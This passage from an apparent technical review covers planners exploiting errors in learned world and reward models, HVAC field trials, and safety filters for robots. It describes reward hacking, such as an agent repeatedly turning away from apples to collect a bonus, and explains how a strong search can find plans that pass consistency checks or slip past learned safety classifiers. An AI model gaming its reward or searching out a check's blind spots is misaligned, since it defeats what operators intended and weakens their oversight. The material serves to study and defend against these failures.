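| DINO-WM, Wall | CEM | 52% | 39% | 76% |
| LeWM, Reacher | CEM | 47% | 37% | 41% |
| JEPA-WM, Wall | MPPI | 32% | 56% | 94% |
| LeWM, Cube | MPPI | 17% | 62% | 72% |
| LeWM, Cube | CEM | 16% | 64% | 79% |
| JEPA-WM, Wall | CEM | 14% | 71% | 75% |
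| LeWM, Push-T | CEM | 8% | 82% | 81% |
| LeWM, Two-Room | CEM | 7% | 77% | 81% |
| LeWM, Two-Room | MPPI | 7% | 86% | 80% |
| JEPA-WM, Push-T | CEM | 6% | 67% | 52% |
| DINO-WM, Push-T | CEM | 0% | 92% | 88% |
| DINO-WM, PointMaze | CEM | 0% | 100% | 92% |

The check helped all seven planners with high adversarial rates, five of them significantly. It did not significantly help the other six and often lowered their success rates, so a designer should measure the adversarial rate before adding the check. With replanning, the check raised CEM's success rate on Cube from 70% to 81% but made almost no difference on Wall, where the rate was already 88%.

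The gain on Reacher was only four points, which shows one limit of the method. Reacher's actions are torques on the joints of an arm, and their effects don't simply add up within a block, so the sum of the torques is a poor summary of what the arm does.

A long enough search may also find plans that exploit the model's errors and still pass the check. When Tian and colleagues doubled the number of iterations on Wall, success with the check fell from 76% to 65%. The check also can't detect errors that create no inconsistency. If a model correctly predicts how an arm moves but not that it will knock over a glass on the way, the predicted movements will still match the planned actions.

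### Updating the model while the agent acts

All these remedies leave the model fixed once the agent starts acting, whereas AdaJEPA, by Wang and colleagues, keeps updating it. Before each new plan, AdaJEPA takes one gradient step on the five most recent transitions, normally changing only the last layers of the encoder and the predictor. It restores the model's original weights after every attempt.

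The update adds only 0.01 to 0.03 seconds to each round of planning and can make up for much missing training data. With 1,000 recordings of a single block shape, it raised success on that shape from 28% to 61%, while a fixed model trained on sixteen times as many recordings reached 44%. In unfamiliar mazes, it raised a gradient planner's success from 53% to 66%, or to 79% when it changed the predictor's first layer instead of its last.

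This remedy suits exploitation well because the planner's choices determine where the model gets corrected. If the planner picks a plan that the model overrates, the next observation reveals the mistake, but only after the agent has carried out part of the plan. Wang and colleagues also found only modest gains when they coloured the moving block or the fixed marker red, probably because the model relied on colour to tell the two apart.

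The optimistic version by Mete and colleagues deliberately makes the model overrate plans. In their measurements, the updated model predicted that its chosen plan would close more of the remaining distance to the goal. When they reversed the sign of the optimistic term to make the model pessimistic, success rates were lower than with ordinary updating (33% versus 45% on a Push-T test and 61% versus 71% on Reacher). Making the model optimistic about only the best candidate plan also worked worse than making it optimistic about all 200.

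In these tests overrating plans paid off, but in the chemical reactor a single overrated plan could exceed the pressure limit.

Updating the model during use also changes the system that was tested. Suppose an engineer measures an adversarial rate of 5% for the original model. If the model is updated after every plan, that figure applies only to the first plan of each attempt. By the thirtieth plan, the model has had 29 updates, which depend on what the agent saw. Resetting the weights stops the changes from accumulating over many attempts, but the engineer still has to test whole attempts with updates on. A round-trip network would also need retesting, since it learned from the original encoder's latent states.

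### Exploiting a learned reward

A planner can also exploit errors in the reward model. If a robot falls off a platform after its dynamics model predicted that it would stop before the edge, the dynamics model was wrong. If the dynamics model correctly predicted the fall but the reward model gave it a high score, a more accurate dynamics model won't help. The apple-arena agent that kept turning away from apples was exploiting its reward, which was a hand-written bonus.

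*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) formally distinguishes model exploitation from reward hacking. It defines a dynamics model as safe if it never reverses the ranking of two policies under the true dynamics. The paper shows how to restate any case of model exploitation as reward hacking, and proves that there is no general way to restate reward hacking as model exploitation.

Tian and colleagues mainly test the dynamics. Their predicted and true costs use the same latent distance, so any gap between them must come from the predicted states. Their adversarial rate is a little broader, because it counts every failure to reach the goal, including any in which the latent distance was misleading. None of these planners used a reward learned from people.

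Bakshi and Bose (2026), in *Goodhart in the Planner*, ran the equivalent test for learned rewards. In most of their experiments, the planner used the true simulator as its dynamics model, so any errors it exploited were in the learned reward. They trained reward models on pairs of clips, much as DROPJ does, and searched with MPPI. Each search considered 256 plans of 20 steps, all variations on the output of a policy trained to imitate recorded behaviour.

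They then weakened or strengthened the search by changing how much MPPI favours the highest-scoring plans. The table shows the true return in four simulated tasks, two of which use a robot arm.

| Task | Source of the reward | Gentler search | Harder search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah | True reward | 884 | 980 |
| Half-cheetah | 2,000 pairs judged by crowd workers | 480 | 262 |
| Hopper | True reward | 575 | 396 |
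| Hopper | 2,000 pairs judged by crowd workers | 468 | 356 |
| Opening a drawer | 500 pairs judged by a program | 707 | 504 |
| Opening a drawer | 2,000 pairs judged by a program | 899 | 948 |
| Sliding a plate | 500 pairs judged by a program | 950 | 436 |
| Sliding a plate | 2,000 pairs judged by a program | 977 | 319 |

In half-cheetah, which gives the clearest comparison, harder search improves performance with the true reward but hurts it with the learned one. Hopper is less clear because harder search hurts performance even with the true reward. The one-legged robot tends to fall after the 20 steps that the planner simulates. More labels made the drawer task safe but not the plate task.

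In one test, a researcher labeled 300 pairs of drawer clips without knowing which clip in each pair was better, and 98% of the definite answers agreed with the true ranking. The robot opened the drawer in all 20 runs with the gentlest search and in none of 20 with harder search. The copied policy opened it in all 10 runs without any planning.

Accurate answers about the labelled clips evidently don't guarantee a good ranking of the plans that a search compares. Bakshi and Bose derive a bound for this. Let $\sigma_e$ be the standard deviation of the reward model's error across the candidate plans, so that an error common to all of them doesn't count. If the planner gives equal weight to the best $k$ of $N$ plans, its true gain over the average plan can fall short of the predicted gain by at most

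$$\sigma_e\sqrt{N/k-1}.$$

For the single best of 256 plans, the square root is about 16. If the predicted scores follow a normal distribution, the top plan scores about 2.8 standard deviations above the average, so a gain is certain only if $\sigma_e$ is less than 18% of the scores' standard deviation. Averaging the best 64 plans instead lowers the predicted gain to about 1.3 standard deviations, but it also lowers the square root to 1.7, which raises the limit on $\sigma_e$ to 73%. This calculation treats the score of the averaged plan as the average of the scores, which is only roughly true, but it still explains why selecting less aggressively can be safer despite the smaller predicted gain.

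Once $\sigma_e$ is as large as the spread of the scores, no weighting of the candidates can guarantee an improvement. Bakshi and Bose use this limit to set how hard the planner searches, estimating $\sigma_e$ from 100 ranked pairs of the planner's own proposals. This rule was the safest remedy they tested, but on the drawer and plate tasks it kept only 86% to 94% of the copied policy's return, so the robot would have done better there without planning.

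The rule also can't detect a mistake that the reward model shares with the person who ranks those 100 pairs. Ensembles of reward models helped in some tasks and hurt in others. Labelling the planner's own trajectories helped most, so this kind of feedback was more useful for learned rewards than it had been for Agrawal and colleagues' dynamics models.

Exploitation also persisted when Bakshi and Bose replaced the simulator with a learned dynamics model, and when the reward model scored images. Their planner used a policy to keep its candidates near the recorded behaviour. According to their analysis, the more the candidates vary relative to the labelled clips, the more labels are needed. A planner that has no policy and starts from random actions would probably need more labels to search safely.

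## Use on robots and in working plants

Planners with learned dynamics have driven small trucks, moved robot arms and controlled the heating in an occupied house. These trials test learned dynamics more than learned rewards, because in most of them a person wrote the objective or supplied a picture of the goal.

### Early robots

In 2017, Williams and colleagues used MPPI to drive a one-fifth-scale truck around a dirt track at high speed. They trained a neural network on recorded driving to model the truck's dynamics. They wrote the cost by hand, with penalties for leaving the track and for straying from a target speed.

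Visual foresight, which Ebert and colleagues described in 2018, controlled robot arms using camera images. The arms collected their own data by handling objects more or less at random, and a network learned from this data to predict the next images. A person could set the goal by marking a point on an object and where it should end up, or by supplying a goal image. Another version used a learned objective, with a classifier trained on example images of success to score the predictions.

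Nagabandi and colleagues (2019) taught a robot hand with 24 degrees of freedom to rotate two balls in its palm with about four hours of real-world data. Their method used an ensemble of dynamics models and a hand-written reward.

### V-JEPA 2-AC in two laboratories

V-JEPA 2-AC had to work in places that its robot data didn't include. The researchers froze its encoder, which had already learned from a large collection of videos. They then trained a dynamics model with about 300 million parameters on less than 62 hours of video from Droid, a dataset of people steering a Franka robot arm by remote control. The 23,000 recordings include both failed and successful attempts. Training used only the images and the gripper's position, orientation and opening, without rewards or labels for the task or its outcome.

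The researchers ran the planner on Franka arms in two labs, neither of which appears in Droid, and collected no further training data there. Each arm had one low-resolution colour camera. The planner could move the gripper at most about 13 centimetres per action, because large movements were rare in the training data and the model's predictions for them were less reliable.

The simplest task was to move the empty gripper to the position in a goal image. In three examples that *V-JEPA 2* reports in detail, the gripper ended less than 4 centimetres from its target. In one of these examples, the action the model rated best pointed in the right direction but was only about half as long as it should have been. The arm could still reach the target because the controller planned again after every action.

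The table shows success rates averaged over the two labs, with ten attempts per lab. Octo is a trained policy that also takes a goal image as input.

| Task | V-JEPA 2-AC | Octo |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 65% | 15% |
| Grasp a box | 25% | 0% |
| Move while holding a cup | 75% | 15% |
| Move while holding a box | 75% | 70% |
| Pick up a cup and place it | 80% | 15% |
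| Pick up a box and place it | 65% | 10% |

The planner did much better than Octo on most of the tasks that involve objects, but the two systems also differ in their networks, data and training method, so the comparison doesn't show how much planning helped. Octo first learned from more than a million recordings of various robots and then learned to copy the actions in Droid. The planner may have an advantage because a dynamics model can learn as much from a recording of a failed grasp as from a successful one, while a policy that copies the failed grasp learns to repeat the failure.

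Small errors in the chosen actions caused many of the failures. The usual way to lift the cup was to put one finger inside it and grip the rim, so the gripper missed if it was slightly out of place. The box allowed more grips, but the fingers had to open wide enough to fit around it.

These percentages are rough, since eight successes in ten attempts are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 44% to 97%. The robot picked up and placed the box in 65% of attempts but grasped it in only 25% of attempts in the grasping task, even though placing a box requires grasping it first. The results evidently depend on how each test was set up, such as where the object started and which goal images the planner received.

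### Camera position and goal images

The researchers tried several camera positions by hand before finding one that worked well in all their experiments. They therefore measured the success rates with the camera already adjusted to suit the model.

The camera's position matters because the model does not receive it as an input. An action such as "move 5 centimetres along the x-axis" is defined relative to the robot's base. If the base is outside the image, the model has to estimate the direction of the x-axis without that reference.

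Suppose its guess is wrong by an angle $\theta$, and the planner chooses a movement that should cover the whole distance $d$ to the target. The gripper then ends up at a distance of

$$2d\sin(\theta/2)$$

from the target. With an error of 30 degrees, about half the distance remains after each movement, and 14% after three. Replanning can make up for that. With an error of 60 degrees, the remaining distance is $d$ again, so the gripper circles the target without getting closer, and with a larger error it moves away. Replanning doesn't help then, because each new plan contains the same error. A task that needs a precise grip will probably fail at smaller errors than a task that only involves reaching.

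A person must also supply the planner's goal images, including the intermediate ones it needs to move an object. *V-JEPA 2* suggests that instructions in ordinary language would be more natural outside the lab. That would require another learned component to connect the words to latent states, and a planner could exploit errors in that component too.

### Robot trials from 2026

Crosby and colleagues also tested their planner on a real lunchbox. A Franka arm had to grip the lip of a cloth lid and open the box within 30 seconds without spilling its contents. As in the simulated kitchen, the planner helped a trained policy only when progress stalled.

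The policy alone succeeded in 40% of 120 attempts when the arm's starting position was varied by up to nine degrees. The researchers trained the value function on these attempts, each labelled a success or a failure. They trained the dynamics model on the same attempts, the policy's 105 original demonstrations, and 45 minutes of practice and free movement around the lunchbox.

The arm succeeded in 60% of 50 attempts with the planner's help. Chance alone would produce a gap this large only about 2% of the time. But the benefit didn't follow a clear pattern. The arm succeeded in 71% of attempts from the most altered starting positions and only 44% from moderately altered ones, probably because each group contained few attempts.

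The planner did not intervene in 16 of the 50 attempts, and all 16 succeeded. It intervened in the other 34, and 20 of those failed. The monitor therefore flagged every attempt that failed, but the corrections were often not good enough.

In trials by Cheng and colleagues, a Franka arm had to open a door and rearrange a T-shaped block. It failed in almost a third of its attempts, even when it replanned at every step.

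All these tests took place on or near a table, and the tasks lasted from seconds to a few minutes. Trials in working plants have been much longer.

### Cooling a data centre

In 2018, Lazic and colleagues described a planner that controlled fans and chilled-water valves on the server floor of a large Google data centre. They fitted its linear dynamics model to data from the building, without a detailed physical simulation.

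A few hours of exploration were enough to train the model. The controls changed in small random steps, within a range that engineers considered safe based on past operation. This limit protected the servers, but it also meant the model learned nothing directly about conditions outside the range.

The engineers wrote the objective by hand. It penalized departures from target temperatures and air pressures, and costly use of cooling. The planner kept conditions under control at a lower cooling cost than the existing controllers, which adjusted each unit by feedback without predicting.

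### Field trials in buildings

The largest collection of published trials is in heating, ventilation and air conditioning (HVAC). *Lessons learned from field demonstrations of model predictive control and reinforcement learning* (Khabbazi, Pergantis and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 104 papers that describe 206 tests in homes and commercial buildings, 183 of MPC and 23 of reinforcement learning.

The typical model in these trials is much simpler than a robot's world model. Two-thirds of the MPC papers used linear dynamics, and most models treated the building as a thermal circuit, in which heat flows between rooms and through walls much as current flows through resistors. These circuit models usually have one to three states per zone. Most controllers planned 2 to 24 hours ahead in time steps of 5 to 60 minutes.

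People specified the objectives. Most controllers minimised energy use or energy cost, and many also penalised uncomfortable temperatures. Most papers imposed the equipment's limits as hard constraints, which no plan may break whatever its score. Limits on room temperature were often only penalties, because on a very cold day it may be impossible to keep every room warm enough, and a planner with hard limits would then find no solution.

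Khabbazi and colleagues considered the savings estimates in 71% of the papers potentially unreliable. They kept tests that lasted at least a week, covered all or most of a building, and compared the planner with measurements of the old controller instead of a simulation of it. They gave longer tests more weight when averaging the 53 that remained. Average cost savings were 16% in homes and 13% in commercial buildings. Energy savings averaged 22% and 15%, respectively, but individual results ranged from a slight loss to savings of 60%.

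Simulated baselines are risky because models of buildings often have errors of 10% to 20%, about as large as the savings researchers want to measure. Whoever tunes the simulation may also unintentionally make the old controller look wasteful.

Short trials can overstate a planner's savings. Walls and furniture store heat, so a planner can use less heating for a few days by letting them cool. The old controller has to warm them up again after the trial ends, and the trial's results leave out that energy. In homes, trials shorter than a week reported average cost savings of 57%, compared with 22% for longer ones.

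### Savings paid for by the room next door

Even long trials can overestimate savings if the planner controls only part of the building. In the commercial buildings the review covered, energy savings averaged 27% when the planner controlled part of the building and 13% when it controlled all of it.

*Small HVAC Control Demonstrations in Larger Buildings Often Overestimate Savings* (Khabbazi and Kircher, 2026) explains the overestimate using a simulated two-zone building. The planner controls one zone, a quarter of the floor area, and an ordinary controller keeps the rest at a constant temperature. For every degree of temperature difference, 45 watts of heat flow between the controlled zone and the outdoors, and 90 watts flow between the two zones.

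If the planner lowers its zone's temperature by one degree, that zone needs 135 watts less heating. But the other zone now loses 90 watts more through the shared wall, and its heater has to replace them. The building as a whole saves only 45 watts, a third of what a meter in the controlled zone would show. In general, when energy prices change slowly, the overestimate divided by the true saving is

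$$\frac{\alpha_{12}}{\alpha_{10}},$$

where $\alpha_{12}$ is the heat flow per degree to the neighbouring zone and $\alpha_{10}$ the heat flow per degree to the outdoors. Here the ratio is 2. For a room with no outside walls, $\alpha_{10}$ is zero and the entire apparent saving is fictitious.

Over five cold days, the planner cut its own zone's heating cost from \$10.17 to \$8.34, an apparent saving of 18%. The other zone's cost rose by \$1.21, so the building saved \$0.62, about 1.5% of its total bill.

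This example also shows how a hand-written objective can go wrong. The planner had a perfect model of its zone, but its objective counted only that zone's electricity, so heat from next door added nothing to the total. The building still saved a little, but with a different layout or different prices, the same objective could raise the total bill.

### A house whose planner learned its cost weights

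*Comparative Field Deployment of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control* (Mulayim, Pergantis and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial that partly departs from the usual practice of learning the dynamics and writing the objective by hand. Two planners each ran for about a month in the same occupied house in Indiana. Both learned a thermal model of the house from about a month of recordings. Every hour, each planner planned 24 hours ahead and sent a new temperature setting to the heat pump's thermostat.

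The conventional planner minimised a hand-written objective that combined energy, peak demand and discomfort. Every 12 hours, it searched for the lowest weight on discomfort that would keep the predicted share of dissatisfied people below 10%, then applied scaling factors that the researchers had chosen by hand.

The other planner, Ibex-RL, also learned the weights in its cost. It solves a planning problem at every step, although Mulayim and colleagues call it reinforcement learning. Before deployment, it fitted its model and weights together to imitate how the existing controller had run the house. Once in use, it updated the weights every night to improve a hand-written reward with the same terms as the conventional planner's cost.

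The learned weight on temperature started close to zero, so the house became cold, and an occupant reported discomfort on the second day. The updates raised this weight to about one during the first day and more slowly afterwards. A likely reason for the low initial weight is that the recordings of the old controller mostly showed a constant thermostat setting, which gave little information about how much comfort the occupants would give up to save energy.

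| | Old controller | Conventional planner | Ibex-RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy saved, adjusted for the weather | – | 18.1% | 20.9% |
| Energy saved, also adjusted for indoor temperature | – | 11.3% | 8.0% |
| Average indoor temperature | 19.9 °C | 19.1 °C | 18.3 °C |
| Predicted share of people dissatisfied | 7.3% | 9.9% | 13.5% |

Ibex-RL appeared to save slightly more energy, at 20.9% (95% confidence interval 2.6% to 38.3%), but adjusting for the colder house removes more than half of that saving. The difference between the planners isn't statistically significant with or without the adjustment. The two planners ran in different winters, with 23 usable days each.

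Occupants made two more complaints about Ibex-RL later in the month. Both times the house was at 18 °C, the temperature they had asked for at that hour. These complaints therefore point to a mistake in the stated preference, which Ibex-RL could not have corrected by learning from the thermostat schedule.

The dynamics model's estimate of how much sunlight warms the house also became negative, which is physically impossible because it implies that sunshine cools the house. Mulayim and colleagues suspect this happened because the planner didn't try out varied settings to gather informative data, and because its planned actions differed from what the equipment did. The planner decided how much power to use but could only set the thermostat, which relied on its own temperature sensor in another part of the house.

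Despite this, Ibex-RL saved energy and kept the house within a couple of degrees of the requested temperature. An hourly planner for a house can work with a crude model because temperatures change slowly and the thermostat's own controller runs the equipment, whereas an error of the same relative size could make a robot arm drop a cup.

Learning the weights reduced the setup work. Mulayim and colleagues estimate that setting up the controller in another house would take about two days for Ibex-RL and five for the conventional planner, plus four days to install equipment in either case. The time saved is a practical reason to expect more plants with partly learned objectives.

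### What plants show about learned rewards

In these plant trials, engineers fit the dynamics to data, write the objective themselves and put hard limits on the equipment. Comfort limits are often softer. Ibex-RL shows that a planner can also learn the weights in its objective, but it corrected those weights using a hand-written reward, not occupants' complaints.

None of the plant trials described here used a reward that came only from people's judgements of behaviour, whereas the apple arena's reward, built from people's sketches, came almost entirely from them. A plant with such a reward may still exist, since Khabbazi and colleagues' review covers only HVAC and excludes white papers, technical reports and theses, and companies have little reason to publish details of their controllers.

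The savings in buildings support planning with learned dynamics in slow systems whose goals are easy to measure, such as holding a temperature or lowering an electricity bill. They can't show whether a planner would exploit a reward model trained on human labels, because the planners in these buildings didn't have one. The closest physical evidence comes from robots such as Crosby and colleagues' arm, whose value function was trained on labelled successes and failures, but there the planner could fall back on a trained policy.

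## Safeguards for planning agents and how far they can be trusted

Planners that control real buildings usually can't exceed the limits of the equipment, even to save energy. A designer can put similar limits on a planner with learned models, either inside its search or in a separate check on every action. The protection is strongest when engineers know which states are unsafe and can bound the model's errors, and weaker when networks have to learn the unsafe states and error bounds from data.

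### Why a reward can outbid a penalty

Suppose a delivery robot earns 1 point per parcel. It can deliver 8 parcels an hour by going around a playground, or 12 by cutting through it. With a penalty of 3 points for cutting through, the shortcut scores 9, so the planner takes it. A penalty of 5 lowers the shortcut's score to 7, so the robot goes around. But if the reward is then raised to 2 points per parcel, the planner takes the shortcut again, because it scores 19 and going around scores 16. With the original reward and a penalty of 5, the planner would also take the shortcut if the reward model overrated it by 2 points.

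A constraint removes unsafe plans before the planner compares scores:

$$\max_A\ \hat J(A)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \hat s_k\notin\mathcal F\ \text{ for } k=1,\dots,H,$$

where $\mathcal F$ is the set of unsafe states. A planner that samples its plans can simply discard every candidate whose rollout enters $\mathcal F$. If the playground is in $\mathcal F$, the robot goes around it whether a parcel is worth 1 point or 1,000.

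A penalty works like a constraint if it is larger than any possible difference in reward between two plans. But a learned reward may have no known maximum, so designers may not know how large the penalty must be. A huge penalty can also make the planner too cautious when its predictions are uncertain. With a penalty of 1,000, a 1% chance of entering the playground lowers a plan's expected score by 10 points, more than the robot earns in an hour on the safe route. Designers can instead use a *chance constraint*, which allows any plan whose probability of entering $\mathcal F$ is below a chosen level.

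Sometimes no plan satisfies the constraint, so the controller needs a fallback action. The controller also checks the constraint only against predicted states, so it can accept a plan that takes the robot into a playground if the dynamics model wrongly predicts that the robot will stay outside.

In *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025) trained a policy to lift a block from between two others, with a penalty for knocking either over. The penalty proved too weak. Even after they tuned the reward weights, the simulated robot knocked a block over in 36% of 50 attempts. The car built by Kazantzidis and colleagues also has no separate constraint, so it can enter an unsafe state whenever its reward model misses a safety requirement.

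### Leaving room for model error

A constraint is more reliable if the planner allows for errors in its predictions. Koller, Berkenkamp and colleagues (2018), in *Learning-based Model Predictive Control for Safe Exploration*, designed a controller that does this while it learns the dynamics. It starts from a rough model $h$, perhaps from physics, and learns the remaining part $g$:

$$x_{t+1}=h(x_t,u_t)+g(x_t,u_t),$$

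where $x_t$ is the state and $u_t$ the action. The controller learns $g$ with a *Gaussian process*, a statistical model that gives both a prediction $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$, which is small near recorded data. If $g$ is as regular as the designers assume, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ every component of the error satisfies

$$|g_j(x,u)-\mu_j(x,u)|\le\beta\,\sigma_j(x,u)$$

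for all states and actions at once. The factor $\beta$ depends on the assumed regularity, the measurement noise and the amount of data. Because the bound covers every action, it still holds for the unusual actions that a search might pick.

The controller uses this bound to predict a region that should contain the next state, then computes each later region from the one before it. The sequence of regions is called a *tube*. Koller and colleagues use ellipsoids because they are easy to compute with. Each ellipsoid has to cover both the Gaussian process's uncertainty and the error from approximating the dynamics as linear around the centre of the previous region, so the regions usually grow with every step. The controller accepts a plan only if the whole tube stays within the limits.

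The agent on a line shows how this works. Its model predicts $x'=x+0.8a$, but the agent actually moves by $a$. Suppose engineers know that the error is at most $0.2|a|$ per step, and that every position from 5 upwards is a hazard. For the plan (2, 2, 1), the model predicts that the agent will end at 4, with a possible error of 1, so the last region runs from 3 to 5. This region touches the hazard, so the planner rejects the plan, which would have taken the agent to 5. For (2, 2, 0), the last region runs from 2.4 to 4, and the planner can accept the plan.

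This constraint also protects against the faulty reward that peaks at 5. The agent moves to 4 and stays there, because any step forward might reach the hazard.

A planner that avoids every hazard within its planning horizon can still crash if the system it controls has momentum. A car travelling at 10 metres per second that can brake at 5 metres per second squared needs 10 metres to stop. If it plans half a second ahead and a wall is 8 metres away, no predicted state touches the wall, but the crash is already unavoidable.

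Koller and colleagues therefore require every plan to end in a *terminal safe set*, a region where a known backup controller can keep the system indefinitely. For a car, this could mean driving slowly in the middle of the lane. After each action, the controller looks for a new plan that leads back to this set. If it finds none, it can continue with the old plan and then switch to the backup controller. As long as the error bound holds, having a safe plan at the start guarantees that the controller will have one at every later step.

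### Checking actions from another controller

In a 2020 review, *Learning-Based Model Predictive Control*, Hewing, Wabersich and colleagues distinguish between controllers that learn the dynamics, controllers that learn other parts such as the objective, and designs in which MPC only checks the actions of a separate learning system. *Linear model predictive safety certification for learning-based control* (2018) describes a check of the third kind. When the learning system proposes an action, the program looks for a backup plan that would lead from the resulting state to a terminal safe set. If it finds one, it carries out the action and stores the backup plan. Otherwise, it carries out the next action of the plan it stored earlier. Wabersich and Zeilinger later called this design a *predictive safety filter*.

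A gentler version, in *Adaptive Model Predictive Safety Certification for Learning-based Control* (2021), changes the proposed action as little as possible. If $u^{\mathcal L}$ is the proposed action, the filter solves

$$\min\ \lVert u_0-u^{\mathcal L}\rVert$$

over all plans whose tube stays within the limits and ends in the terminal safe set. It then carries out $u_0$, which equals $u^{\mathcal L}$ if the proposal was already safe.

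The filter ignores the reward, so it can guard a planner with a bad reward model just as well as it can guard a trained policy or a human driver. But it prevents only the harm that its limits describe. A limit on distance from the edge would not have stopped the apple-arena agent from repeatedly turning away from apples to collect a bonus.

A filter can also leave the agent stuck. If the planner doesn't take the filter into account, it may keep proposing the action that the filter just rejected. A planner that included the constraint in its own search could look for a different plan that satisfies it.

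### What the guarantees assume

Koller and colleagues guarantee that the system stays within its limits for the whole run with probability at least $1-\delta$. The guarantee requires a directly measured state, a correct assumption about how irregular the unknown dynamics are, explicitly specified limits, and a safe region with a working backup controller. Koller and colleagues acknowledge that such a region is hard to find for general systems. The predictive safety filter requires the same kinds of information. If the assumptions are false, $\delta$ does not bound the real risk.

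*Pixels to Proofs* (Nath, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2026) applies tube-based planning to agents that see only images. In one task, a robot arm must move a cube without lifting it above a certain height. The controller plans in a learned latent state, and both the error bound and the unsafe set come from data.

| | Koller and colleagues | Nath and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Current state | Measured directly | Encoded from recent images |
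| Error bound | Covers every state and action if the dynamics are regular enough | Covers transitions that resemble held-out recordings |
| Unsafe states | Outside written limits | Recognised by a classifier trained on labelled images |

Nath and colleagues set the error bound with *conformal prediction*. They measure the model's errors on transitions held out from training, sort the errors, and choose a value that few exceed. To allow a total failure probability of $\delta$ over $T$ steps, they allow $\delta/T$ per step. With $\delta=0.05$ and $T=20$, this is 1 in 400, and the method needs at least 399 held-out transitions to give a finite bound.

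The calculation is valid only if the new errors are *exchangeable* with the held-out ones, meaning roughly that they come from the same distribution. A search can break this assumption because it may favour actions whose results the model predicts badly. Nath and colleagues try to limit the problem by calibrating on varied starts and goals, and by keeping the tube among latent states that resemble the calibration data. But the predicted states in an adversarial plan can all resemble that data too.

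The classifier for unsafe states has a similar weakness. Suppose it misses 2% of unsafe states and the planner considers 100 unsafe candidates. If the mistakes are independent, there is an 87% chance that at least one passes. If that candidate also earns more reward than the safe ones, the planner will tend to choose it. A high reward can't override a learned constraint, but the search can still find states where the constraint is wrong.

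### Filters for hazards seen only in images

Some failures are easy to recognise in an image but almost impossible to describe with equations. For example, nobody can write down all the positions and movements that will make a robot spill sweets when it picks up an open bag. Nakamura and colleagues built a *latent safety filter* for such cases. People label images in which a failure has already happened, and a classifier $\ell$ learns to give the latent states $z$ of those images a negative score.

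The filter also has to recognise states in which failure is inevitable but hasn't happened yet. It therefore trains a safety value function, which, leaving out a discount, satisfies

$$V(z)=\min\bigl\{\ell(z),\ \max_a V(z')\bigr\},$$

where $z'$ is the state that the world model predicts after action $a$. The value is the worst score the robot will encounter if it does its best to stay safe. An ordinary sum of rewards could let later successes make up for a failure, but the minimum can't. When the filter receives a proposed action, it predicts the next state, and if the value there is too low, it carries out the action of a separately trained fallback policy. In one recording, a robot knocked over two blocks. The classifier reported a failure at step 28, when they had fallen, while the value function turned negative at step 14, when they began to tip.

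In the block-lifting task, the filter reduced the rate of dropped blocks from 36% to 20% of attempts and raised the success rate from 64% to 80%. Nakamura and colleagues also tested a filter that estimates the probability of failure. At its stricter setting, blocks fell in 22% of attempts, but the robot left the task unfinished in 70%.

For tests on a real Franka arm, the filter was trained on 1,300 recordings, including 150 demonstrations in which the bag spilled. A policy that had learned a risky way of lifting the bag spilled sweets in 11 of 15 attempts without the filter and in 4 of 15 with it. In three of those four, only one sweet fell out. A careful policy spilled one sweet in 15 attempts, both with and without the filter.

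Nakamura and colleagues trained the filter only on red Skittles bags, but it also prevented spills with green and purple ones. It did not prevent spills with classic or peanut M&M's bags, which are stiffer. The researchers suspect that the encoder recognised the M&M's bags but the dynamics model predicted their movement badly. They say the filter has no formal guarantee, since the world model, the classifier and the value function can all be wrong.

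### Unfamiliar states and confident mistakes

A world model may predict a safe outcome when its training data didn't include the hazard. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) shows a simulated car driving towards a failure region missing from the training data. The model predicts that the car will enter the region and then jump to a safe place.

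Their filter treats unfamiliar transitions as failures too. An ensemble of networks predicts the next latent state, and their disagreement $u$ measures how unfamiliar the transition is. The score becomes

$$\min\{\ell(z),\ \kappa(\epsilon-u)\},$$

which is negative if the state looks like a known failure or if $u$ exceeds the threshold $\epsilon$. The constant $\kappa$ sets the scale of the second term. Because the value function uses this score, the fallback policy learns to stay in familiar territory.

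Seo and colleagues tested the filter on a simulated arm that has to pull the middle block out of a stack of three. Over 1,000 starting positions, the unfiltered policy failed in 41% of attempts. The earlier type of filter, which accounts only for labelled failures, reduced this to 30%, and the new one reduced it to 20%. The new filter also replaced more actions than the earlier one (38% compared with 7%) and left the task unfinished more often (8% of attempts compared with 1%). In a test with a real arm playing Jenga, the researchers replayed 50 action sequences that had brought the tower down, and the new filter prevented more collapses than the earlier one.

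Seo and colleagues calibrate $\epsilon$ on familiar recordings, which gives a statistical guarantee that this filter rarely flags a familiar transition as unfamiliar. The guarantee doesn't limit how many dangerous transitions the filter misses. In a driving test, raising the threshold by 0.3 cut the share of unsafe states that the filter detected from 95% to 43%.

The networks in an ensemble can also agree when they are wrong. Cao and Bansal (2026), in *When World Models Lie*, added a slippery zone where a simulated car moved 1.5 times as fast as in training. The camera images still resembled those from training, so the networks made the same wrong prediction and the car crashed.

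Cao and Bansal's own filter compares each predicted latent state with the one that the encoder infers from the next observation. It uses recent errors to choose a radius $q$ and takes the lowest safety value within that distance of the prediction:

$$\bar V(\hat z)=\min_{\lVert z-\hat z\rVert\le q}V(z).$$

In the slippery zone the errors grew, the filter became more cautious, and the fallback policy steered the car away in time. The researchers then replayed a real arm's throws of a tomato from a dustpan towards a bin. When they gave the world model delayed images, the new filter prevented twice as many failures as the best of the three older ones. It needed about 40 milliseconds per step, compared with about 18 for the others.

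This filter can react only after the prediction error appears, which may be too late when the robot is at the edge of a platform. Cao and Bansal prove a limit on how often the error exceeds the chosen radius, but they don't claim to guarantee that the robot stays safe.

### When the latent state leaves out the hazard

No threshold helps if the encoder has discarded the information that separates safe from unsafe states. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) tested this with a CEM planner that steers a ball through a maze. The researchers placed a block at a random position where the camera could see it. If a filter refused an action, the ball braked.

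One comparison tested three safety filters. The first reads the planner's latent state. The second does the same, but its world model was also trained on safety labels. The third has its own encoder, trained only on those labels. All three were calibrated to accept about 2% of hazardous actions.

| Filter | Block hazards accepted | Safe actions refused | Goals reached | Episodes ending in contact |
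|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 72% | 48% |
| On the planner's latent state | 15% | 30% | 39% | 4% |
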